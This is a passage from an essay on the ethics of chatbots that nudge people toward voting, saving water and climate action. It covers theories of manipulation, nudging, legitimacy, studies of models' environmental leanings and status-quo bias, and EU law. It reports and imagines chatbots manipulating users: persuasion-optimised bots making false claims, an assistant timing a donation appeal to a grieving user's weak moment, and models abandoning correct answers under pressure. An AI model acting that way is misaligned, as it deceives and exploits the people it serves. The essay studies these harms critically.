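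In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that to manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of certain standards: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should fit the situation. This covers trickery well but has trouble with pressure. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging needn't have any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 extension of the view, on which pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. Trickery and pressure would then both work by causing a mistake. This is an attractive way to unite the two, but the parent may not have made a mistake, because peace may well have been worth the price of a phone.

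Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose their method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. For example, a car salesperson might say, "Imagine your colleagues' faces when they see you in this." The salesperson may sincerely believe that the car suits the buyer, but on Klenk's account this is still manipulation if they would have used the line even if it told the buyer nothing useful. Parents who steer small children often fit this description too, and Klenk accepts that their manipulation is often permissible.

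Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, whether a salesperson is manipulating depends on how alert the customer is, because a trick the customer sees through is no longer hidden. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by also using the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, which can include tricks that fail. But this doesn't help with tactics that were never hidden, such as an open guilt trip.

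### Does a manipulator need intentions?

Sunstein holds that manipulation must be intentional, so cold weather doesn't manipulate people even when it changes what they do without making them think. Susser and colleagues agree, and also require that someone meant the influence to be hidden. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the manipulator must be trying to cause a false belief or misplaced emotion. Klenk says the manipulator must have an aim but needn't intend to hide anything, mislead anyone or wear anyone down.

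This difference matters for chatbots because their methods can emerge without anyone choosing them. In the British political experiments, for example, some chatbots sent whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive. A water utility that trained a chatbot in the same way to maximise water savings could end up with one that makes residents feel ashamed in front of their neighbours, even though nobody at the utility chose that method. It is also doubtful whether a language model intends anything. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead or hide, there may be no manipulator in this case, even though residents receive the same messages a manipulative copywriter would send.

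The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to deal with machines that influence people but may lack intentions. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that a machine can't manipulate, but many people will find both answers unappealing. We could say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. Or we could look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in the system or in its designers.

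For a chatbot that promotes a public good, it makes most sense to look at the designers. The utility set its program to maximise savings and gave no weight to whether the messages contained good reasons. This is the indifference Klenk describes, and the designers could have acted differently. They can't excuse themselves by pointing out that no employee wrote the shaming message. It is harder to say how much care they should have taken. A utility with a million customers couldn't practically check every message by hand, as the Beijing team did, but it could read a sample and stop rewarding the program for savings achieved through shame.

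### A reminder, a whale and a late-night message

Three invented cases show where the accounts differ.

- An election office's chatbot sends a text saying when the polls open and where to go.
- An animated whale, harsher than the beluga in *OceanChat*, says that plastic killed its calf and asks how many bottles the user threw away this week.
- Marta has used the same assistant for years to plan meals and write letters. It has stored that her mother died of lung disease, and that she finds it hard to say no when she is tired. At eleven at night on the anniversary of the death, it suggests a donation to a clean-air charity, without saying why it chose that moment.

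| Is it manipulation? | Polling hours | Guilt-inducing whale | Late-night appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | No, if its purpose is obvious | Yes |
| Sunstein | No | Depends on how much room it leaves for thought | Probably |
| Noggle | No | Only if the guilt is unfounded or excessive | Yes, if she gives against her better judgement |
| Klenk | Only if the sender didn't care whether it informed anyone | Yes, if the designers chose guilt only because it works | Yes, if the designers chose the timing only because it works |

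The reminder can become manipulative even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a campaign sends it only to people who will probably vote for its candidate, and makes it look like a public service. The recipients learn the correct polling hours but are wrong about why they are getting the message, much like the smokers in the story about the bribed officials. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about Minnesota, which told residents that 90% of people there pay their taxes. They think this true statement was plausibly manipulative, depending on whether the state hid its purpose.

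A campaign might test 16 messages and keep whichever one raises turnout most, without caring about its content. Under Klenk's definition, the campaign would be manipulating people even if the winning message gave the polling hours. In ordinary speech, that label would be too harsh. Klenk can reply that careless influence isn't always wrong, but then calling a message manipulative is less useful for deciding whether to send it.

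The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the cartoon whale. Susser and colleagues argue that an open guilt trip can't be manipulation. If people can't resist it, they say, it is coercion, and if people can resist it but give in, they have simply acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits someone who buys a refillable bottle to stop feeling bad about the whale. Klenk discusses a father who tells his grown-up daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. Most people would call that manipulative, even if she sees exactly what he is doing.

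On Noggle's account, we have to ask whether the guilt is deserved. Someone who buys bottled water out of habit may have a little to feel guilty about, but someone who can't afford the greener product, as some *OceanChat* participants told the animals they couldn't, has much less. The same sentence can therefore be fair to one user and manipulative to another. Unlike a poster, a chatbot could ask about a user's circumstances before trying to make them feel guilty.

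Philosophers also disagree about who decides which emotions are fitting. In the 1996 version, the influencer's own view counts, so the father isn't manipulating his daughter if he sincerely thinks she should feel guilty. Others use an objective standard, under which he probably is. The objective standard is better for chatbots, because people who build a chatbot to reduce plastic waste usually believe strongly in the cause. If they were judged by their own view of how guilty users should feel, they would hardly ever count as manipulative.

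On Sunstein's account, manipulation is a matter of degree, so the whale can be more or less manipulative. An emotional campaign isn't automatically manipulative; his example is vivid public warnings about texting while driving. The whale leaves users plenty of room for thought if it tells its story, answers questions about plastic and lets them disagree, but much less if it starts crying whenever they change the subject.

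The late-night appeal resembles a case that Susser and colleagues discuss. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could help advertisers reach teenagers when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied that it let advertisers do this, but Susser and colleagues say that doing so would have been "manipulative beyond any doubt". Marta's assistant also acts covertly, using personal data to reach her at a weak moment. It takes advantage of her trust too, since she has no reason to expect a program that helps with her letters to promote a charity.

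Now suppose the assistant tells her that it is writing tonight because grieving people give more. Its influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have to say that it is no longer manipulating her. The other three accounts allow us to say that it still is. I think that is right, because the central wrong seems to be that the assistant is using her grief, whether or not it admits it.

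Using stored details to time a message isn't wrong in itself. Marta's morning bus reminder also uses them, but it arrives when the information is most useful and helps her do what she has already decided to do. The late-night appeal is timed for when she is least able to refuse.

A chatbot avoids manipulation on all four accounts if it is open about its purpose, leaves people room to think, appeals only to feelings that the facts support, and uses arguments because they are good ones. An operator therefore doesn't have to settle the philosophical dispute.

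### The defence of nudging, and why conversation strains it

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on the grounds that some presentation is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and that people can easily choose differently. They also propose a publicity principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government shouldn't use a method it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens.

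The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the first argument with a story about a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job off the train as the doors close. Similarly, every layout influences people, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of that influence. The argument is weaker still for chatbots. A chatbot that answers a question about travel has to mention some option first, but its designers don't have to make it start the conversation, remember a bereavement or answer a refusal with another argument.

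The second argument works well for defaults. Sunstein cites evidence that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy, and concludes that a green electricity tariff isn't manipulative merely because the city makes it the default. But a chatbot, unlike a form with a box to untick, can respond to a refusal by asking why and trying again. That was useful when Marta objected that the bus took too long. But the same design could go on to bring up her exhaust fumes, and then her daughter's lungs, until she agreed or closed the app. She could leave at any time, but until she did, she would have to keep refusing something that sounds like a friend. Designers can prevent this by having the chatbot treat a clear "no" as final unless the user brings the subject up again.

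Publicity is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet. Anyone can photograph a cafeteria or a form and complain about it, but usually only one person sees a conversation. An agency should publish its instructions to the model, but the model writes new sentences for every user. Officials might honestly defend an instruction to "give plenty of facts" without knowing that many of the chatbot's claims were false, as they were in the British political experiments. To defend the method, officials would have to know what the chatbot says to users. They could find out, for example, by letting outside researchers read conversations that users have agreed to share.

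In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) coined the title term for nudges that draw on large amounts of data and keep changing in response to what each person does, unlike the fixed placement of salad in a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues worry that hypernudges are both hidden and aimed at individual weaknesses, which makes them much harder to resist.

Like a hypernudge, the Beijing chatbot kept revising its advice. But the students had volunteered their data and could see that the aim was to save energy and water. Adapting advice to a person isn't manipulation if they know about it and the advice improves as a result.

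In the British experiments, selecting replies by their predicted effect increased their persuasiveness far more than personalising them did. The danger of a hypernudge may therefore come less from what a chatbot knows about someone than from training it to get results by whatever means work.

### What happens when people know about the nudge?

Experiments with defaults suggest that an operator can be honest about a nudge and still influence people. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had one kind of care preselected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

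Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found much the same in a laboratory experiment where participants could contribute money to reduce carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both didn't significantly weaken the effect.

Similarly, a chatbot changed political opinions far more by arguing openly than by arguing covertly. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that discloses its methods and then writes to people for months, and people might tire of a nudge once they know about it. But so far there is little reason to think operators gain much from secrecy.

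Disclosure removes the objection that the influence is hidden, but not the other objections. Sunstein points out that subliminal advertising wouldn't become acceptable if the cinema announced it beforehand. The defaults may have still worked when disclosed because people didn't bother to change them. If so, people knew about the influence but didn't think any harder about the choice.

Designers can also ask people to reflect before nudging them. In an online experiment on diet with 3,074 participants, Sanchayan Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that this led to more sustainable food choices than the nudge alone. A chatbot is well suited to this approach because it can ask what someone cares about before it suggests a meal. Choosing food in an online experiment is easier than changing a diet, so the result shows that reflection needn't weaken a nudge, but not that it changes what people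 eat in the long run.

People's sense of being manipulated is hard to measure, as the experiment on shipping choices shows. Rüger and colleagues asked 110 students to imagine buying a €59.99 hoodie online and showed each of them a screenshot of a chatbot at the checkout. For 47 students, the chatbot had preselected sustainable shipping. The other 63 read that 76% of customers had chosen it. On a six-point scale, the likelihood of choosing standard shipping averaged 4.48 with the default and 3.66 with the message about other customers.

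Rüger and colleagues measured "perceived manipulation" with a single statement, "I felt as if the chatbot had guided my decision." Agreement averaged 3.06 with the default and 3.89 with the message. Agreeing doesn't mean that someone felt wronged, because useful information also guides decisions. The researchers estimate that the feeling of guidance accounted for about a quarter of the difference in shipping choices. But it is equally possible that students said the message had guided them because they had already found it convincing.

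The comparison was also unfair to the default, because the students couldn't leave the preselected option in place. They saw only a picture and then rated their choice on a scale. Since every student saw one of the two nudges, the experiment can't show whether either worked better than a neutral chatbot. It gives designers no good reason to prefer the message about other customers, and it doesn't show whether people resent being nudged.

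### Can a good aim excuse a manipulative method?

In everyday speech, calling something manipulation is already a criticism. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. He writes in *Manipulation* that a manipulative act can be good, for example when it protects a spouse from a serious health risk.

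Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which almost everyone would accept. In a more ordinary case, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing, but persuading her honestly would have been better. On this view, manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed, and anyone who wants to use it should first look for an honest alternative.

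How serious manipulation is depends on why it is wrong. Sunstein argues that it insults people's dignity and takes away some of their control over their own lives. He also argues that people usually know their own situation better than outsiders do. A water utility that shames a household for its long showers, for example, may not know that someone there has a skin disease. The second objection would not apply to a kind and perfectly informed manipulator, who would avoid such errors, but the first still would.

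Most of this debate concerns manipulating people for their own good, while saving water mainly helps others. We generally have more right to interfere with people who harm others than with people who harm only themselves, but the gain from each act of manipulation also matters. In the town with the shared reservoir, the net gain was $15 a month for each household that cut back, or $150,000 for all 10,000. To get that $150,000 by manipulation, the town would have to manipulate 10,000 households for a gain of only $15 each, while the interrogator manipulates one person and saves many lives.

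Any excuse for manipulation must also rest only on the benefit it adds over honest methods. If honest messages would cut water use by 10% and shaming people would cut it by 11%, the extra percentage point has to justify the shaming. In the petition experiments, the strategies differed only modestly in effect. As long as open methods work about as well, an operator can't claim that manipulation was necessary.

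Advocates sometimes defend manipulation on the grounds that the other side did it first. They argue that if car advertisements can show attractive couples on their way to glamorous parties, a city can make drivers feel guilty. Sunstein takes this argument seriously for cigarettes, where decades of advertising had made smoking look attractive before governments put frightening pictures on the packets. The argument is strongest when the response corrects a mistake, for instance by making a real danger vivid. A city that exaggerates the harm from one car journey gives drivers a second false belief instead of correcting the first.

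Consent is a better justification. An alcoholic might ask his wife to use any technique she can think of to keep him sober, and Sunstein accepts that manipulation with consent can be compatible with autonomy. A majority vote doesn't have the same effect, because individuals who don't want to be manipulated can still object. A chatbot, unlike a poster, can ask each person for consent. Marta might tell hers to be merciless if she drives on a Tuesday, and she could withdraw that permission the following week.

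Manipulating people without their consent can make them distrust later appeals. Residents who find out that their utility made up their neighbours' water savings may not believe it the next time it says that the reservoir is nearly empty. Susser and colleagues think we should tolerate even less interference in politics than in shopping, because making up one's own mind matters more in politics. A good aim is also a weak excuse for manipulating voters, because both campaigns in an election usually believe that the country will be better off if they win, so both could use that excuse.

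## Who decides which behaviour a chatbot should encourage?

A chatbot can be open, accurate and polite and still encourage something its users never agreed was good. People disagree about whether everyone should vote, and about whether shorter showers distract from more effective environmental policies. Someone still has to choose the aim, and an elected government, a charity and a technology company have different claims to that role. General assistants complicate this choice because their answers already favour certain positions on environmental questions, even when nobody has told them to encourage anything.

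### Governments, charities and companies

An elected government has the strongest claim to choose aims for everyone, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. In the town with the shared reservoir, the council answers to the households that would both be inconvenienced by saving water and benefit from it. If the council votes on a target in public and then builds a chatbot to help residents meet it, people who object know whom to complain to.

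The council would lose this claim if it used the chatbot to stay in office, for example by sending voting reminders only to districts that support it. Its claim is also weaker when the aim concerns people's private lives, such as how many children to have. Governments also have power over people's homes and benefits, so a tenant in public housing may not feel free to ignore a friendly suggestion from the landlord.

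People may distrust a government even when it has the right to choose which behaviour a chatbot encourages. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025. New York City's MyCity chatbot told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal there. The city has since taken it down. A resident who had followed that advice would have good reason to doubt the city's next chatbot, whatever behaviour it encouraged.

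A charity or campaign needs no mandate from voters, because anyone may argue for a cause. Its supporters join freely, and opponents can answer it. But it should be honest with the people it writes to about who it is, who pays for it and what it wants. A clean-air charity can no longer claim to be just one participant in a debate if it calls its chatbot a neutral travel adviser, or if it lets a donor with a commercial interest choose the chatbot's advice without saying so.

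A company that runs a general assistant is in a weaker position to decide which behaviour to encourage. Its users can leave, which gives it some legitimacy, but they came for help with a letter or a recipe, not to join a cause. The company can justify supporting aims that users bring and setting limits that protect people from harm. Steering millions of people toward its own idea of a good society is much harder to justify, even if the company describes that idea in a written policy. Opponents also usually find an assistant's influence harder to see and answer than a charity's campaign, because it is spread over private conversations.

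Commercial interests could also affect the choice. AI companies are considering advertising, and in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* Van der Ven imagines oil companies sponsoring a chatbot's description of climate change and its solutions. Even without advertisers, a company can change what its models recommend by changing their training, and users may not notice.

The scholar Broersen hopes that chatbots can steer citizens and politicians toward more ambitious climate policies, and argues that they are more reliable than individuals because training on enormous amounts of text smooths out extreme views. DUB's *AI as a climate ally?*, an opinion piece on Utrecht University's news site, counters that models reproduce the biases in their data, so a large amount of text doesn't make them objective. Even if a model could accurately predict how much a carbon tax would cut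 emissions, how much people should pay for that cut would still be a political question, which nobody has elected the company behind the chatbot to answer.

### Should everyone vote?

Election offices usually treat higher turnout as a good thing, and Australia requires its citizens to vote. One argument for a duty to vote is fairness. Everyone benefits from a government that voters can remove, so people who leave the voting to others are free riders.

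Another argument is that a vote has a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Suppose one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The victory would be worth $30 billion in total, so a vote for that candidate has an expected value of $3,000 to the country and takes perhaps an hour.

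The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), denies that there is a general duty to vote, because people can contribute to society in other ways, such as by doing useful work or volunteering. But he argues that people who do vote have a duty to vote well, since those who vote from ignorance or prejudice help to impose bad government on everyone else. One bad vote does almost no harm, just as one car hardly affects the air, but Brennan thinks that people shouldn't join in a collectively harmful activity when they can easily avoid it. He concludes that uninformed citizens who aren't going to learn more should not vote, even though they have a legal right to.

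The value of a vote in the calculation above depends heavily on what the voter knows. The expected value of voting is *q* × *B* × (2*p* − 1), where *q* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is the value of the better candidate's victory and *p* is the probability that the voter picks that candidate. With the same figures, someone who picks the better candidate 60% of the time adds $600, someone who guesses adds nothing, and someone who is right 45% of the time does $300 of harm. Brennan's own argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because it concerns the harm that bad voters do together.

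The philosopher Julia Maskivker's *The Duty to Vote* (2019) argues that we have a duty to vote with care because doing so helps other people without burdening us much. On this view, someone who knows too little should learn more rather than stay at home. Brennan's advice could also make the electorate, which already skews toward people with higher incomes, less representative. If people with less education were more likely to judge themselves uninformed and abstain, politicians would have even less reason to pay attention to them. The people most confident in their mistaken beliefs might also not realise that the advice applied to them.

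Brennan and defenders of a duty to vote could both accept a chatbot that helps people learn about a ballot measure before they vote, as BallotBot did in California. They would disagree about the Finnish text reminder, which mainly raised turnout among people who had been unlikely to vote and gave them no information about the candidates. Defenders of a duty to vote would welcome the extra turnout, but Brennan would want to know how much the new voters knew.

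An election office can tell everyone when and where to vote, and offer information to those who want it, without settling this dispute. Doing so helps people act on a decision they have made themselves. If the office calls voting a duty, it takes a side. Telling uninformed people to stay at home would be far worse, even if Brennan is right, because officials would then be influencing who elects them.

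### Shorter showers or a carbon tax?

The dispute about the environment is over whether individuals or the system should change. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish policies that help individuals behave better within the existing system (the "i-frame") from policies that change the system's rules and institutions (the "s-frame"). A chatbot that suggests shorter showers is an i-frame measure, and a carbon tax is an s-frame one. Both researchers spent years working on individual behaviour and now think this emphasis was a mistake.

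Part of Chater and Loewenstein's case is that nudges have had small effects. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people, which found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points. Studies in academic journals had reported an average of 8.7 percentage points, largely because journals tend to publish successes. Even a nudge that changes most people's behaviour can achieve little. When Swiss electricity customers were given a green tariff by default, over 85% of individuals kept it for years, but Chater and Loewenstein argue that this mostly moved existing green electricity from one customer to another.

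Chater and Loewenstein's more serious criticism is that focusing on individuals draws support away from systemic policy. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein see this as a way to make climate change look like a matter of personal responsibility instead of regulation. A chatbot that asks people to drive less could have the same effect, though its designers might want the opposite.

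Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) had already tested the idea in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, using six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. They asked participants whether they supported a carbon tax, and told some that the government could also make green energy the default. TABLE, a platform for debates about food and the environment, summarises the results of the first surveys.

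| Survey | Support for the tax when it was the only option | Support for the tax when the green default was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first survey | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's effect on transport and heating costs | 46% | 38% |

Mentioning the nudge clearly reduced support for the carbon tax in the first survey, but the drop was of borderline significance in the second and could be due to chance in the third. Stressing the cost of the tax reduced support far more, so concern about cost is a bigger obstacle to a carbon tax than chatbots are.

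Evidence from outside these surveys supports the same conclusion but is also modest. Chater and Loewenstein describe an experiment in Japan in which households that reported their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that one green act slightly reduces support for environmental policy.

One reply is that people can do both, and Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two approaches can complement each other. To encourage individual acts without weakening support for policy, Raimi (2022) suggests that campaigns ask for specific acts that make a large difference, be accurate about how much those acts achieve, choose acts related to the policies they want, and present each act as a step toward a larger goal. A chatbot following this advice might suggest that Marta take the bus, tell her how little one person's switch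 does for the city's air, and mention a proposed bus lane.

The advice about accuracy has some experimental support. When Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the green default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still supported the nudge. Chatbots that exaggerate the benefits of small acts may therefore reduce support for policies like the tax, as well as mislead people. Chatbots that describe those benefits accurately may avoid this effect.

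No experiment seems to have directly tested whether a green chatbot reduces support for systemic policy. *OceanChat* offers a hint that it doesn't, since its talking sea animals strengthened intentions to use less plastic without changing support for climate policies. But all its participants encountered a message about the sea, and the study wasn't designed to answer this question.

A chatbot can also ask for systemic change. In Britain, conversations with chatbots persuaded many people to sign petitions. The operator therefore chooses between individual and systemic change, which again raises the question of legitimacy. A charity may openly ask people to support a carbon tax. A government that used a public chatbot to get residents to lobby for its own bill would be using their money to campaign. Public agencies may therefore prefer to ask for shorter showers, partly because that is less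 controversial, and this preference is what worries Chater and Loewenstein.

### How green are general assistants?

General assistants have no instructions to promote the bus or a carbon tax, but their answers still favour some views over others. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, June 2026) compared 31 language models with the German public, using 17 questions from a 2024 survey of 2,552 people. Some questions measured emotional responses ("affect"), such as whether environmental destruction outrages the respondent, and others measured how people think about environmental issues ("cognition"). A model's "attitude" here means only the pattern of its answers.

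Nineteen models scored above the German average on both measures, and only four scored below it on both. The difference was moderate, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that would include about two-thirds of Germans. Scores did not clearly vary with the models' size or country of origin, although both Grok models tested were among the six lowest scorers.

The questions mix facts with values. One is whether climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany, and a model that agrees may simply reflect the science. Another is whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, which climate science can't settle. A company has good reason to keep its model agreeing on the first kind of question and much less reason to keep it agreeing on the second, but a single score for greenness combines the two.

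A model's lean also changes with the user. When Kunkel and colleagues told three models about the user's role, for example with "I am a CFO", the models' scores moved toward the views one might expect such a person to hold. On scales from 0 to 10, the average shift was 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Users can also change a model's factual answers. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers kept disputing correct answers about the climate. All 15 models eventually accepted something false, though not on every question. An assistant may therefore reinforce a user's existing opinion more than it promotes a green one.

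These leanings matter only if they influence people. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, found that models' answers express coherent beliefs about environmental, social and corporate governance issues, and that these can shape people's judgments. But changing people's judgments does not mean their habits will change.

### Why green models can advise against change

Other research suggests that chatbots are cautious about environmental change. Hamish van der Ven and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions. They stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors. This bias would suit companies that want to avoid attention,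 though it differs somewhat from the one Chater and Loewenstein fear because it doesn't put the burden on individuals.

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a larger study published by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in October 2026, tested whether chatbots favour whatever is already in place. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%, and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots, which produced 28,800 responses in total.

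In one dilemma, a political adviser asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds are migrating, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. But when the pause is already policy and the adviser asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

Overall, the chatbots supported existing plans about twice as often as new ones (70% versus 34% of the time). DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, but 7.5 is a ratio of odds. Odds are how often something happens divided by how often it doesn't, which gives 70/30, or 2.3, for existing plans and 34/66, or 0.5, for new ones. The ratio between these odds is about 4.5. The published figure is higher, probably because it comes from a statistical model that compares similar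 scenarios.

This bias isn't always bad for the climate. When pausing the turbines for birds was the new option, the chatbot's caution favoured keeping them running. It would also protect an existing carbon tax from repeal. Wynes and colleagues worry because much of what is now in place produces high emissions, but their evidence on household advice is mixed. They found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. For cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots generally recommended electric models less often than people in the user's country were already buying them.

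This caution can be reconciled with the green survey answers in several ways. A chatbot can agree that environmental destruction is outrageous without making any trade-off, but to give advice about a policy it has to weigh competing aims. People show the same gap when they tell a researcher that they care about the climate and then drive to work. The policy dilemmas also set cutting emissions against other good aims, such as biodiversity and equality, so a chatbot could have environmental reasons for rejecting a plan.

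The models in Kunkel and colleagues' study were greener than the average German, but not necessarily radical. Most valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, estimates the damage per tonne at 300 euros. Models trained on past text may also produce familiar solutions more readily than new ones.

Models' caution may have less to do with the environment than with how they handle hard choices in general. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models gave more altruistic answers than people in social dilemmas, where individuals can give something up for the group. In moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing.

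Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, however the question was worded. In the wind turbine example, answering "no" leaves things as they are, whether the question is about starting the pause or ending it. The apparent preference for the status quo might therefore be partly a tendency to say "no". Repeating the dilemmas with questions where "yes" leaves things as they are would help to separate the two.

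### Ways to settle the aim

Public consultation suits aims that affect everyone, such as a target for saving water. Gordon argues that governments already collect plenty of opinions but rarely act on them. The city of Evanston, Illinois, had data showing that life expectancy in one mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the figures, it invited residents to examine them, add local knowledge and discuss possible next steps. Gordon says this left residents willing to work with the city instead of suspicious of it. In the Dorchester area of Boston, community groups are building their own chatbot, On the Porch, using sources they trust.

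Consultation is biased too, because people favour existing arrangements. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large sample of people in Ireland evaluated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. They rated it lower when told it was planned than when told it was already in place. A council that consults only before building a scheme may therefore hear more opposition than it would a year after building it. If the council ran a trial and then consulted again, residents could judge the scheme from experience.

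Officials shouldn't save money by asking a language model what the public thinks. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' answers with those of 978 Americans and found that the models understated how much people's opinions varied. A council that relied on such answers could miss the residents who most object to its plan.

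Another solution is to let each user choose the goal. Marta might want to save money on parking, while one neighbour wants to reduce emissions and another wants no advice at all. This respects people's judgment and fits the evidence that reminders and plans work best for people who already want to act. But it can't fully solve the reservoir problem, because the chatbot would mostly help households that already care about saving water. Someone also has to write the list of goals, and people may just accept the first one.

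Even when users choose the goal, a model can influence how they reach it. For *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 respondents to a German election survey and asked it to recommend a party to each. For just over half, the recommended party would have matched their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change better overall. The study warns that such a tool could also nudge voters toward the "right" parties while appearing neutral. Voters who set the goal would still need to see why the model chose one party over another.

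The third option is for an assistant to have no public aim unless the user asks for one. This is a sensible default for a company because it leaves causes to people who have openly taken them up. It also spares users unrequested advice, such as a warning about beef when they ask for a chilli recipe. But when someone asks which car to buy, even an assistant with no declared aim has to put one first, and the research on status quo bias suggests that its choice won't be neutral. The company would need to test for such biases and tell users about them. Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new, though this helps only those who know about the bias.

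How an assistant offers advice matters as well. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced decisions that often lead people into error. Some got no AI advice, some had to click for it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce people's biases, but how well it did so depended on how the advice was offered and on the type of bias. The decisions didn't concern public goods, so the experiment can't show which design is best for green or civic advice.

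The three approaches can work together. In a drought, the council could consult residents and set a target for the town. Its chatbot could then let each household choose how to contribute, or opt out. A general assistant would mention the drought when someone asked about watering the lawn, because it is relevant, but wouldn't bring up the target while helping with a child's homework.

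## What do law and company rules allow?

The law requires few of the safeguards described so far, which range from public consultation to an easy way of opting out. In the European Union, a chatbot that asks people to save water mainly has to tell them it is an AI and handle their data properly. Chatbots that try to get people to vote face more rules, some of which don't apply until December 2027. American law mostly targets deception and unwanted calls. Some AI companies restrict the use of their models for political campaigning more than the law does.

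The EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for a list of "high-risk" uses, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. By October, standards bodies had published only one of them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

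| EU rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Political advertising regulation | Labels on political messages and limits on targeting | 10 October 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
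| AI Act, Annex III | Extra duties for systems meant to influence voting | 2 December 2027 |

### Why the ban on manipulation misses most nudges

*Article 5* of the AI Act bans manipulative systems, but only if they meet several conditions at once:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It changes people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
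- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Most green and civic messages don't meet even the first condition for a ban under Article 5. A text with the polling hours or an accurate bus timetable deceives nobody. If a water utility's chatbot invented a figure for the neighbours' savings, the message would be deceptive and might well change what a household did. But taking shorter showers isn't a significant harm, so Article 5 wouldn't ban the false figure, although consumer law might.

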